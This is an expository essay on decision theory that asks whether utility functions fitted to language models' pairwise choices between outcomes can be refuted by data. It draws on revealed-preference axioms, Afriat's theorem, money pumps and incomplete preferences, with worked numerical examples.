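# Can Data Refute a Utility Function Fitted to an AI System's Choices?

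## How a utility function is fitted to a language model's choices

A utility function assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for more preferred options. Economists have fitted such functions to consumers' purchases for decades. More recently, AI researchers have begun to do the same with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, repeat this with thousands of pairs, and look for numbers that reproduce the answers. Some researchers interpret these numbers as a description of what the model values.

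In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and told the models to reply with only the letter. They then used these choices to fit a utility to each outcome, and report that the fit improves as models get larger. Several later studies copy this procedure.

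Fitting a utility function to a model's answers is informative only if some possible answers could not be fitted by any numbers. The obvious candidate is a cycle, in which the model picks a kayak over a horse, the horse over ten dollars, and ten dollars over the kayak. If each pick shows a strict preference, the kayak's utility would have to be greater than itself, which is impossible. Whether real answers ever form a cycle of strict preferences depends on how researchers interpret a single pick and on the assumptions they make before computing any utilities.

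### Options, preferences and numbers

An option is anything the chooser could pick, which here is a short text describing an outcome. A menu is the set of options available to the chooser on one occasion, and a choice is the option the chooser picks from it. In the procedure above, every menu has two options.

A preference relation records which options the chooser holds to be at least as good as which others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses this relation to define strict preference and indifference. The chooser strictly prefers x to y if x is at least as good as y but y is not at least as good as x. The chooser is indifferent between x and y if each is at least as good as the other. A preference relation is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y at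 least as good as z, x is also at least as good as z.

Preferences may not meet either condition. Completeness fails if, for example, a person cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda but does not regard them as equally bad either. A prompt that accepts only "A" or "B" will still get an answer from such a chooser, so the data will not show the gap in their preferences. Transitivity is easiest to doubt for indifference. If each of a thousand cups of coffee has one more grain of sugar than the last, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but almost anyone can tell the first from the thousandth and may prefer one of them.

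If preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive, a utility function can represent them. Let u(x) be the number of options that x is at least as good as, including x itself. Suppose x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so u(x) ≥ u(y). Now suppose x is not at least as good as y. By completeness, y is at least as good as x, and so, by transitivity, y is at least as good as everything that x is at least as good as. The count for y also includes y itself, which the count for x does not, so u(y) > u(x). Therefore u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y, which is what it means for u to represent the preferences. A utility function rationalises a set of choices if maximising it requires those choices or, on a looser reading, permits them.

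The proof doesn't depend on how the chooser works internally. For example, a utility function perfectly fits the choices of a ten-line program that always returns whichever text comes earlier in the alphabet, even though the program stores no utilities. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" to mean only that a model's behaviour can be explained as if preference orderings had generated it, and they explicitly make no claim about the mechanism.

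The scores in the proof are ordinal, meaning that only their order matters. If 3, 2 and 1 represent a ranking of three outcomes, then 100, 2 and −5 represent it just as well. In a cardinal utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps also matter, and only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. A ranking alone doesn't determine the relative sizes of the gaps. In the classic construction, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, they come from preferences between gambles. For example, a chooser who is indifferent between a horse for certain and an even chance of the kayak or the ten dollars places the horse halfway between the two. Researchers who work on language models usually infer the gaps from how often the model chooses each outcome. If it chooses one outcome over a rival 95% of the time and another over the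 same rival 60% of the time, they place the first further above the rival, which already relies on a theory of why the answers vary.

### The procedure

The studies differ in detail, but the outline is common to them.

1. The researchers write the outcomes as short texts.
2. They select pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers all 10,296 pairs of its 144 scenarios. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues start from a random selection, fit provisional utilities, and then ask mainly about outcomes that have had few comparisons and whose provisional utilities lie close together.
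3. They ask about each pair in both orders, because many models favour whichever outcome stands under a particular letter. Chawla and colleagues also use four wordings of each question and random labels.
4. They repeat each question. Mazeika and colleagues ask every prompt ten times, hence twenty times per pair. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) instead reads the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model's output.
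5. They add up the answers over both orders, which gives each outcome a rate of wins against the other.
6. They search for the utilities whose predicted rates come closest to the observed ones. The usual choice is a Thurstonian model, in which each option's utility is drawn from a normal distribution.
7. They use the fitted utilities to predict pairs that played no part in the fitting. Held-out accuracy is the share of these for which the utilities predict the more frequent answer.

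Adding up a model's answers over both orders determines whether a reversal counts as inconsistency or indifference. Suppose a model answers "A" every time, whichever outcome is labeled A. Its choice of outcome reverses completely when the order is swapped, but the combined answers split 50–50, and the fitting treats them as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues defend this coding because utilities fitted to the combined answers predict held-out choices markedly better. That is a reasonable argument if the model has a utility function. It is less helpful for testing whether the model has one, because the coding turns a possible inconsistency into a tie before the test begins.

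### Three outcomes worked through

Here are invented tallies for three outcomes, with ten answers in each order.

| Pair | Wins for the first-named outcome when under A | When under B | Total of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayak against horse | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Horse against ten dollars | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Kayak against ten dollars | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The model usually chose the kayak over both the horse and the ten dollars, and the horse over the ten dollars, so any three numbers in that order represent the majority answers. Researchers can choose how strictly the answers must follow the ranking. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses two standards. The lenient one requires the model to choose the higher-ranked option in every pair with a probability of at least one half, and the strict one requires at least nine tenths. If the tallies are close to the true probabilities, this model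 meets the lenient standard but fails the strict one, because 16 and 14 out of 20 are below nine tenths.

We can also predict the last row of the tallies from the other two if we assume that the difference between two utilities is normally distributed across trials, with the same spread for every pair. A win rate of 80% then puts the kayak 0.84 standard deviations above the horse, and a rate of 70% puts the horse 0.52 above the ten dollars. The kayak should therefore be about 1.37 above the ten dollars, which corresponds to a win rate of 91%, or about 18 wins in 20. The invented tally is also 18, so two utility differences account for all three win rates.

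If the last row instead showed the ten dollars beating the kayak 15 times out of 20, the majority answers would form a cycle, and no three utilities could reproduce them. A computer would still return best-fitting utilities. A least-squares fit to the three distances puts the kayak and the ten dollars practically level and the horse about 0.16 below both. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the model has almost no preference among the outcomes, although it answered each question with a clear majority. The failure is visible only when one compares the predictions with the tallies. The fitted utilities rank the ten dollars above the horse, but the horse won that comparison 14 times out of 20.

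### From shopping baskets to prompts

The idea of inferring preferences from choices comes from demand theory, which studies how purchases respond to prices and income. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed rebuilding that theory on observed purchases alone, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", because nobody could measure utility. His main condition was that if a consumer buys one bundle of goods when a second is affordable, they do not buy the second on another occasion when the first is affordable. This rules out direct reversals but not longer cycles. Houthakker objected in 1950 that Samuelson's approach could not settle whether a utility function describes the consumer's preferences, except in the unrealistic case of two commodities. He solved this problem by extending the condition to chains of choices of any length.

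Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem applies to a finite list of purchases, which is all an observer ever has. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a test needs some added condition, because a constant utility function ranks all bundles equally and so rationalises any purchases. Afriat's theorem therefore requires utility to rise with the quantity of goods. Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and a shopper buys one apple and two pears for 5 when two apples and one pear would have cost 4. The shopper could have bought the cheaper bundle plus a little more fruit, so the chosen bundle must have higher utility. If the prices are swapped the next week and the shopper buys two apples and one pear, the same reasoning gives the opposite ranking, so no increasing utility function fits both weeks. The theorem states that an increasing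 utility function fits the purchases unless they contain a cycle like this one, in which each bundle was chosen when the next was affordable and at least one was chosen when the next was strictly cheaper.

Where there is no such cycle, Afriat's method produces the utilities. It assigns each purchase a number u and a positive weight λ such that, for any two purchases X and Y, Y's u is at most X's u plus X's λ times the extra cost of Y's bundle at X's prices. These are finitely many linear inequalities, which a computer can check. Suppose the shopper instead buys two apples and one pear in the first week and one apple and two pears in the second. Each week the basket costs 4 and the other bundle would have cost 5, so u = 0 and λ = 1 for both purchases satisfy the inequalities. The utility of a apples and p pears is then the smaller of a + 2p − 4 and 2a + p − 4. Both baskets score 0, and nothing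 the shopper could have afforded in either week scores more.

Beck (2024) remarks in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that Samuelson's programme set out to remove utility from economics and ended by supplying tools for constructing it. Economists now estimate utilities from the menus they have observed and use them to predict choices from menus they have not, and the work on language models has the same design. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, however, that the classical theory presumes a single agent with explicit budgets, while tests on language models have to use the prompt in place of a budget. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes holding the model's role or persona fixed within each batch of questions, so that the test does not mix the choices of several characters. The lack of prices matters more here, because unspent money made the shopper's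 preference strict and a forced choice between two texts has no equivalent.

### What a fit leaves open

Three questions are easy to run together:

- Does some utility function fit the choices?
- Is it the only one that fits?
- Does the system have the preferences that the function describes?

Whether any utility function fits depends on the recorded choices and the rule for reading them, and different rules can give different answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven recent models and found a mean held-out accuracy of 0.944. Chawla and colleagues tested seven other models on different questions and found inconsistencies that, by their test, no single ordering with independent noise explains. Even with the same models and questions, the two results would not necessarily conflict, because held-out accuracy depends only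 on which outcome wins more often, while Chawla and colleagues also compare the sizes of the win rates.

A utility function that fits a model's choices is never the only one, because any rescaling that keeps the options in the same order fits equally well. The choices often leave the order undetermined too. If a model has picked the kayak over the horse and over the ten dollars, but has never been asked to choose between the horse and the ten dollars, a ranking that fits its answers can put either one second. More data of the same kind do not always settle the function's shape. By Afriat's theorem, any finite list of purchases that fits an increasing utility function also fits an increasing concave one, in which extra goods bring diminishing returns. Such a list therefore can't refute concavity without ruling out every increasing utility function. When a researcher reports that a fitted function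 has a feature like concavity, that feature may come from the fitting method rather than from the model's choices.

Whether the system has the preferences depends on what a preference is. On the view that Beck attacks, preferences in economics are patterns in choice, so any model whose choices are regular enough has preferences, and so does the alphabetical program. On the rival view, preferences are mental states that help to cause choices, and a good fit is at most evidence for them. Zhou and Ackerman tested for one effect such states might have. They asked models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. Judges who did not see the promised outcome preferred the text written for a high-utility outcome to the one written for a low-utility outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons,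 which is indistinguishable from chance. Text written after the models were simply urged to work hard won 76.8%. These results count against treating the utilities as incentives, at least on these tasks and provided the models took the sponsor's promise at face value, but they do not refute the utilities as predictors of which letter a model will pick.

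## Strong and weak necessitation: what a single choice commits us to

When a model picks the kayak over the horse, the researcher records only a letter. To infer a utility function from that letter, the researcher needs a rule that connects choices with preferences, and there are two natural candidates. Strong necessitation is the thesis that choosing x when y was available necessitates a strict preference for x over y. Weak necessitation is the thesis that such a choice necessitates only that x is at least as preferred as y, so the chooser may be indifferent. The kayak's utility must therefore be higher than the horse's on the strong thesis, and at least as high on the weak one.

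Economists make nearly the same distinction when they ask whether a preference relation rationalises some choices. *Classical Abstract Choice Theory* (Chambers and Echenique, 2016) treats every such problem as a comparison of data with a theory, and explores two ways for the data to be consistent with it. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) says that a preference relation strongly rationalises the choices if the options chosen from each menu are exactly the best ones on that menu, and weakly rationalises them if the options chosen are among the best. When the chooser takes one of two options, a relation that strongly rationalises the choice must rank that option strictly above the other, while one that weakly rationalises it must rank it at least as high. The weak version suits what the 2018 paper calls partial observability, where the experimenter sees what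 the subject took but not what else the subject would have been willing to take.

The match isn't perfect. The economists' strong version also covers subjects who may take both options, and it then counts the two as equally good, whereas strong necessitation concerns the choice of one option over another. The theses also go further than the definitions. An economist can adopt either kind of rationalisation as a convention for a particular data set, but the theses are claims about what choosing necessitates, and they may be false of some choosers.

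### What bare choices can refute

On the weak thesis, no record of choices can refute the hypothesis that the chooser maximises a utility function. Given any finite record, with menus of any size, we can assign every option a utility of 0. Every option on a menu then has the highest utility available, so maximising this function permits whatever the chooser took. In the lecture slides *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, Dean draws the same conclusion about choosers who take one of several best options.

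Suppose a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. On the weak thesis, these choices require u(A) ≥ u(B) ≥ u(C) ≥ u(A), so the three utilities must be equal. Any three equal numbers meet this requirement, so the cycle narrows down the possible utility functions but doesn't rule them all out.

The strong thesis turns the same choices into u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which no numbers satisfy. More generally, suppose we draw an arrow from each chosen option to every other option on its menu, and call a route along the arrows a cycle if it returns to its start. On the strong thesis, a utility function fits a finite set of choices if and only if the choices contain no cycle. Utility must fall at every arrow, so if there were a cycle, its first option would have a higher utility than itself.

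Now suppose there is no cycle. Let the utility u of each option be the number of options on the longest route that begins there, including the option itself. This number is finite because, without a cycle, no route visits an option twice, so no route can contain more options than there are. If the chooser took x over y, putting x in front of the longest route from y makes a route from x with one more option. Hence u(x) ≥ u(y) + 1, so x has the higher utility, as the strong thesis requires.

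For example, if a model picks the kayak over the horse, the horse over ten dollars and the kayak over a coffee mug, this method gives the ten dollars and the mug a utility of 1, the horse 2 and the kayak 3. The ten dollars and the mug can tie because the model never had to choose between them. The method fails when A, B and C form a cycle, because one can follow the arrows forever and no route is the longest.

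Even then, the refutation assumes that A is the same option on both menus where it appears and that the chooser's preferences did not change between questions. The shortest cycle has two steps, A over B and then B over A. So on the strong thesis, a model that changes its answer when asked again has no utility function, unless the researcher allows for noise.

*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya, 2010) explains in general terms why the two theses differ so much. What can falsify a theory depends on what the data can express, and the paper distinguishes between not observing a preference and observing that a preference is absent. To detect a failure of transitivity, an observer must establish that x is at least as good as y, that y is at least as good as z, and that x is not at least as good as z. On the weak reading, a choice never establishes the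 third condition. If the model picks C over A, then C is at least as good as A, but A may also be at least as good as C. On the strong reading, the same choice establishes that A is not at least as good as C.

### The weak and strong axioms

Economists test choice data for conditions whose names make them easy to confuse with the two theses. The weak axiom of revealed preference is Samuelson's condition applied to menus: if a chooser takes x from a menu containing y, they never take y but not x from a menu containing both. Dean's slides show that a cycle can satisfy this axiom, using the choices of A over B, B over C and C over A. No pair of options occurs on two menus, so no choice reverses another, but no utility function requires all three choices.

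A menu with all three options would expose the problem. If the chooser took A from it, they would reverse their earlier choice of C over A. Taking B or C would reverse another earlier choice. But experiments on language models usually offer two outcomes at a time, and if a researcher asks about each pair only once, the weak axiom can't fail.

The strong axiom is Houthakker's extension of the condition to chains. In the simplified form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference*, if the chooser takes X when Y is available and takes Y when Z is available, they never take Z and not X from a menu containing both. The same holds for longer chains. When the chooser takes exactly one option each time, this is the no-cycle condition proved above. According to the entry, the two axioms are equivalent if the observer has choices from every menu of up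 to three options, which is why the three-option menu helps. Collecting all those choices quickly becomes impractical as the number of outcomes grows, since 500 outcomes form more than 20 million menus of three.

### From preference back to choice

If preferences guide choices at all, it is hard to deny that strict preference necessitates choice. Someone who strictly prefers the kayak to the horse, and has to take one of them, takes the kayak. But this principle is the converse of strong necessitation and doesn't support it, because an observer needs to infer the preference from the choice.

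If preferences are complete, the converse thesis yields weak necessitation. Suppose the chooser takes x from a menu of x and y. They don't strictly prefer y, because if they did, they would have taken it. By completeness, if x were not at least as good as y to them, they would strictly prefer y. So x is at least as good as y to them.

The converse thesis does not entail strong necessitation. A chooser who is indifferent between x and y and takes x satisfies the converse thesis, which places no constraint on choices between equally good options, but violates strong necessitation. Weak necessitation, in turn, entails the converse thesis. If the chooser strictly preferred x but took y, weak necessitation would make y at least as good as x, contradicting the strict preference. Given completeness, then, the converse thesis and weak necessitation are equivalent. A researcher who assumes only that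 a model acts on whatever strict preferences it has is therefore committed to weak necessitation, under which the constant utility function fits whatever the model does.

### A dollar that restores the contradiction

The constant function succeeds by declaring every option equal, so a premise that rules out some of those ties can defeat it. Suppose that money is always wanted: for every option X, the chooser strictly prefers X plus $1 to X alone. Now let the chooser take A over B plus $1, B over C plus $1, and C over A plus $1. Even on the weak thesis, these choices together with the premise require

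u(A) ≥ u(B + $1) > u(B) ≥ u(C + $1) > u(C) ≥ u(A + $1) > u(A).

No utility function satisfies this chain, and the same would be true with only one added dollar. If the chooser takes A over B plus $1, B over C, and C over A, one strict inequality remains, so u(A) must still be greater than itself.

On the weak thesis, a utility function fits a finite set of choices and strict premises if and only if no cycle contains a strict step. We have just seen why no utility function fits a cycle with a strict step. If there is no such cycle, we can sort the options into groups, placing two options together whenever a route of choices and premises leads from each to the other. No strict step connects two members of a group, because the route back would complete a cycle containing that step. No route can leave a group and return to it either, because every option along the way would belong to that group.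 The longest-route method can therefore number the groups instead of the individual options. Each choice leads to an option in the same group or a lower-numbered one, and each strict premise leads to a lower-numbered one, so assigning each option its group's number gives a utility function that fits them all.

A refutation of this kind is only as secure as its premise about money. Choices alone can't establish that premise if we read them weakly. If a model picks A plus $1 over A, that choice shows only that A plus $1 is at least as good, and a model that is indifferent to money might choose the same way. Choices can contradict the premise, as when a model picks A alone over A plus $1, but support for it has to come from elsewhere. For human shoppers, it comes from ordinary knowledge of how people use money. A language model has no obvious use for a dollar, so a researcher might prefer another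 premise, such as that curing two patients is better than curing one.

Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, generalise this move with a version of Afriat's theorem that also covers choices between lotteries and between payments at different dates. In such results, as Dziewulski and colleagues describe in their survey, the researcher supplies an ordering of the options and tests only for utility functions that increase along it. The ordering might, for example, rank a lottery higher if it offers better odds of larger prizes.

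A premise of this kind can also help to recover the preferences themselves. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues consider an experimenter who asks a subject with continuous preferences over bundles of goods to choose from more and more pairs. Without further assumptions, preferences that fit every answer so far can still approach complete indifference as the answers accumulate, whatever the subject's real preferences are, even under strong rationalisation. But suppose that the subject always prefers more of every good and that the experimenter considers only continuous preferences with the same property. If the pairs eventually cover the whole range of bundles, any preferences that weakly rationalise the answers approach the subject's own, so the experimenter never has to treat a choice as strict. The paper's later version, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers,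 Echenique and Lambert, 2019), replaces "more is better" with the weaker condition that, whenever x is at least as good as y, there are options x′ and y′, arbitrarily close to x and y respectively, such that x′ is strictly better than y′. Complete indifference fails this condition, and so does any ranking of a finite list of unrelated outcomes, since none of them has close neighbours.

### The same idea with budgets

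In a shop, prices show the observer which steps are strict. Suppose a shopper has 2 to spend each week and buys one item.

| Week | Price of an apple | Price of a banana | Price of a punnet of cherries | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Apple |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | Banana |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Cherries |

In the second week the shopper could have had the cherries for the same money, so the banana is at least as good as the cherries. By the same reasoning, the third week shows that the cherries are at least as good as the apple. In the first week the shopper could have bought two bananas for the price of the apple, so the apple is at least as good as two bananas. If more fruit is always better, two bananas are strictly better than one, so the apple is strictly better than one banana. The three weeks therefore form a cycle with one strict step, and no increasing utility function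 fits them, although no purchase directly reverses another.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP), the condition in Afriat's theorem, rules out any cycle of purchases in which at least one step reveals a strict preference. A purchase reveals a weak preference for the chosen bundle over any other the buyer could afford, and a strict preference if the other bundle cost less. The money the buyer would have had left over makes the preference strict, as the dollar does in the sweetened cycle.

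If the banana costs 2 in the first week instead of 1, the strict step disappears. A utility function that counts items now fits all three purchases, because no item ever costs less than 2 and the shopper can't afford more than the one item a week they bought. GARP permits this cycle, but the strong axiom forbids it because each week the shopper could afford a different bundle that they chose in another week. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that purchases satisfy the strong axiom if and only if they fit a well-behaved utility function with a single best bundle on every budget. This rules out ties for first place, so the strong axiom treats every purchase as the strong thesis does.

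The leftover money must also be able to buy something. If the banana costs 1.50 and the shop sells only whole fruit, the remaining 0.50 is useless, and the shopper might have been indifferent between an apple and a banana. Dziewulski and colleagues cite a result by Polisson and Quah that a utility maximiser can violate GARP when all goods come in whole units. Their result also shows that this can't happen if at least one divisible good is for sale, even if the observer doesn't see it. Short texts about kayaks and asteroids also come in whole units, which is one reason to give language models budgets to spend instead.

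The dollars also give a rough idea of what a violation might cost. Suppose the chooser in the sweetened cycle has a B and three dollars, and that their other money doesn't affect their choices. They will give up the B and a dollar for an A, then the A and a dollar for a C, then the C and a dollar for a B. They then have a B again but have lost three dollars. Economists call this a money pump. As *Revealed Rationality* notes, some indices measure how much money an adversary could extract from a set of budget choices in this way, and these indices are positive exactly when GARP fails.

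### Picking between equals

Suppose a shopper buys one of two tins of the same soup, then buys the other the next day. On the strong thesis, each choice shows a strict preference for the tin taken, so the shopper has contradicted themselves. On the weak thesis, the two choices together imply that the tins are equally good, which is the sensible conclusion. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Is The Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference Falsifiable?* recounts Amartya Sen's use of this objection against Samuelson's version of the weak axiom, which classes switching between two options as irrational even when the person is indifferent between them.

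Ties can also produce longer cycles. If a chooser is indifferent between A, B and C and tosses a fair coin for each pair, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. On the strong thesis, one in four such choosers would appear to have no utility function, even though a constant function describes them all. A model that always picks the option listed first will produce a cycle every time if each of the three outcomes is listed first once. Adding a dollar to the rejected option in each pair separates these cases from cycles of strict preference. An indifferent chooser who wants money will take the option with the added dollar each time, so it won't repeat the original cycle.

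Ties in utility seem common enough to matter in practice, at least when people choose consumer goods. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 laboratory subjects choose more than one item from each of 50 menus. Most of them came close to maximising a utility function, and their choices revealed at least one non-trivial indifference, typically more than three. If the experiment had allowed only one item each time, the strong thesis would have turned those indifferences into strict preferences. Ties should hardly ever occur between unrelated outcomes if utilities can take any value on a continuous scale, and almost every choice that maximises utility would then reveal a strict preference. Relying on this is risky for language models too, because Mazeika and colleagues deliberately concentrate their questions on outcomes whose provisional utilities lie close together.

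Gerasimou's design suggests that the strong thesis is reasonable when subjects know they may take both options, since taking only one is then evidence that they prefer it. *Preference Identification* likewise reserves strong rationalisation for cases where the observer knows that the subject has taken every option they were willing to take. A researcher could add "either" to the permitted answers in a prompt, but this helps only if the model uses the word when it is indifferent and not to avoid hard questions.

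Alternatively, the observer could repeat the question and list everything the chooser ever takes. The Institute for New Economic Thinking article argues that this protects the weak axiom from Sen's objection but makes it unfalsifiable. After a thousand choices of x over y, the chooser might still take y next time, so no finite number of observations proves that y is unacceptable. This is logically correct, but it applies to most claims that something never happens. A researcher can reasonably set a limit in advance and accept some risk of error.

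Some defenders of strong necessitation would not make it depend on the experiment. Many economists of the Austrian school hold that acting for an end demonstrates a strict preference for it over the alternatives, so nobody ever acts from indifference. This makes the thesis true by definition, but it means that the shopper with the soup strictly prefers the left tin on Monday and the right tin on Tuesday, and the observer has to accept a change of preference whenever someone reaches for a different tin. The strong thesis is also useful because it makes utility hypotheses refutable without a premise about money, but its usefulness isn't evidence that a particular pick came from a strict preference.

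### When neither option is at least as good

Weak necessitation gives the right result in the soup case, but it fails for choosers with incomplete preferences. Suppose the person who cannot rank the extinction of the giant panda against the destruction of the pyramids has to save one and picks the panda. It follows only that they had no strict preference for saving the pyramids, not that they regard saving the panda as at least as good. The converse thesis still holds for this person, because they never act against a strict preference, but deriving weak necessitation from it requires completeness.

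Bossert and Suzumura (2007) use two kinds of rationalisability that separate these cases. An option is a greatest element of a menu if it is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and a maximal element if nothing else is strictly better. The two coincide when preferences are complete. For someone who cannot compare the panda with the pyramids, both options are maximal but neither is greatest.

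A small improvement can distinguish indifference from a gap in preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this test by the philosopher Ruth Chang. An observer finds that someone is willing to choose either of two options, then adds a small bonus to one. If the two were equally good, the person should now choose the one with the bonus. If the person is still willing to choose either, the options were incomparable. The test assumes that the person values the bonus, as the entry points out, so it needs the same kind of premise as the sweetened cycle.

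When choices are forced, two may be enough to rule out every utility function. Suppose someone picks saving the panda over saving the pyramids, and then picks saving the pyramids over saving the panda and gaining $1. On the weak thesis, and assuming the person always wants more money, saving the panda is at least as good as saving the pyramids, which is at least as good as saving the panda and gaining $1, which is strictly better than saving the panda alone. No utility function fits these rankings. That conclusion is correct, since a utility function implies complete preferences and this person's are incomplete. But the person has made no mistake by their own standards, because neither choice went against their preferences.

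*Why Not Subagents?* uses pizza toppings to show that a lack of preference can't always be treated as indifference. Someone prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. If having no preference meant indifference, pepperoni and mushroom would each have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore the same utility as each other, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni.

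Allowing for incompleteness also means that the sweetened cycle doesn't show that a chooser's preferences are intransitive, although it still rules out every utility function that increases with money. Suppose a chooser prefers A plus $1 to A, B plus $1 to B, and C plus $1 to C, but cannot compare any other pair of these six options. These preferences are transitive, and they permit the choice of A over B plus $1, B over C plus $1, and C over A plus $1. Only a choice such as taking A when A plus $1 was available would contradict them.

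One reply is that sensible choosers would not keep such gaps, because gaps can cost them money. Someone who has the panda and a dollar may swap them for the pyramids, and then swap the pyramids for the panda alone. Each swap is permissible, but together they leave the chooser a dollar poorer with nothing gained. Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions, and he thinks one assumption crucial to the argument for completeness is probably false. A chooser can keep the gap and avoid the loss by remembering what they have given up and refusing anything strictly worse. After trading the panda and a dollar for the pyramids, they would decline to trade the pyramids for the panda alone. Their record then contains two choices, the pyramids over the panda plus $1 and the pyramids over the panda.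 A utility function with the pyramids at the top fits both, even on the strong thesis, although the chooser has never preferred the pyramids to the panda.

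## Rescuing a refuted fit: redescribed options, beliefs, errors and changed preferences

On the strong thesis, picking A over B, B over C and C over A rules out every utility function, provided the options and the model's preferences stay the same between questions. The model also has to understand the options as the researcher does, and each pick has to reflect a preference rather than an error. Philosophers call such premises auxiliary assumptions, and a utility hypothesis doesn't predict any choice without them.

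Someone who wants to keep the utility function can therefore blame the cycle on any of these four assumptions. If the hypothesis and the assumptions together imply that no cycle will occur, a cycle shows that at least one of the five is false, but not which. Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999) note in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis* that this difficulty, known as the Duhem–Quine thesis, arguably affects every empirical test. In practice, the main question is whether the rescued hypothesis could still fail some other test.

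### Splitting one option into several

In *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, Thoma (2021) describes someone who chooses coffee over tea one day because she prefers the taste, and tea over coffee the next because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. If we describe the options only as coffee and tea, her choices form a cycle. If we distinguish drinks on a relaxed day from drinks before a meeting, the cycle disappears, because she never faced the same pair of options twice.

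Dasgupta and colleagues adapt a similar case from Amartya Sen. A party guest takes an apple when the tray holds several apples, oranges and pears, but an orange when it holds several oranges and only one apple. If we describe the options as "take an apple" and "take an orange", the guest violates the weak axiom. But taking the last apple is rude, so the guest may reasonably regard it as a different option from taking one of several.

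These people are not confused, but the same move can remove any cycle. We can treat "A when B was the alternative" as a different option from "A when C was the alternative", and do the same for B and C. The three picks then involve six options, each on only one menu. If we give each chosen option a utility of 1 and each rejected option 0, the function fits even on the strong thesis. We could have built such a function whatever the model had picked. We also lose the ability to predict. An ordinary utility function that ranks a kayak above a horse and a horse above ten dollars implies that the model will pick the kayak over the ten dollars. With the redescribed options, the first two picks imply nothing about the third.

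In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a rule to block this move. We may treat two options as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, because climbing frightens him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But Maurice prefers climbing to staying at home, because he thinks it cowardly to stay at home after turning down a climb. He can argue that staying at home after refusing a climb is a different option from staying at home after refusing a trip to Rome. Broome's rule allows this only if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for a preference. A kayak that the model could have exchanged for a horse does not differ in any comparable way from one that it could have exchanged for ten dollars, so a cycle among those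 outcomes is still a cycle under Broome's rule.

The drawback of this rule is that the test no longer uses choices alone, since whether Maurice's choices refute a utility function depends on what we think of cowardice. We can usually rely on shared opinions about what matters to people, but it is less clear which differences could justify a language model's preference.

Dasgupta and colleagues doubt that an observer can ever rule out every redescription that would remove the violation, because each option has infinitely many features and the chooser's behaviour doesn't show which of them the chooser considers relevant. They allow an exception if the observer controls every conceivable feature of the environment and knows it, but they find this extremely unlikely. Experiments on language models come closer to such control than most experiments do. A researcher who runs a model on their own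 computer can start a new conversation for each question and repeat the prompt exactly, so there is no important meeting unless the prompt mentions one. The model might still respond to some detail of the wording, but the researcher can change one detail at a time and check whether the cycle remains.

### A model that picks whatever comes first

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, piled alphabetically. The person ignores the contents and takes whichever file is on top, so they choose A. An observer might wrongly conclude that they prefer A to B.

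If a language model always picks the first-listed answer, its picks among outcomes can form a cycle. But if the options are redescribed as "the first-listed answer" and "the second-listed answer", a utility function that places the first above the second fits its picks perfectly.

Unlike the menu-by-menu redescription, the redescription by list position makes a risky prediction, that the model will reverse every choice of outcome when the researcher swaps the order. This is a good hypothesis about the model's behaviour, but it does not save the original hypothesis. The researcher wanted to know whether the model prefers kayaks to horses, and a utility function over list positions does not rank them. Treating "a kayak listed first" and "a kayak listed second" as different options would bring the outcomes back in, but it breaks Broome's rule, because an outcome's place in a list is no reason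 to want it more. The cycle therefore still counts against a utility function over outcomes.

A chooser can also combine real preferences with a habit about position. Rubinstein and Salant discuss a condition on choices from ordered lists called partition independence. It requires that if a list is divided into parts, and the chooser picks from each part and then from the winners, the result is the same as picking from the whole list. Choosers who satisfy it behave as if they rank the options, possibly with ties, and resolve each tie by taking either the first or the last of the tied options. For example, a model might rank a kayak and a horse equally, both above ten dollars, and break the tie by taking whichever is listed first. Its picks between the kayak and the horse would then depend on the order, but its picks between either of them and the ten dollars would not.

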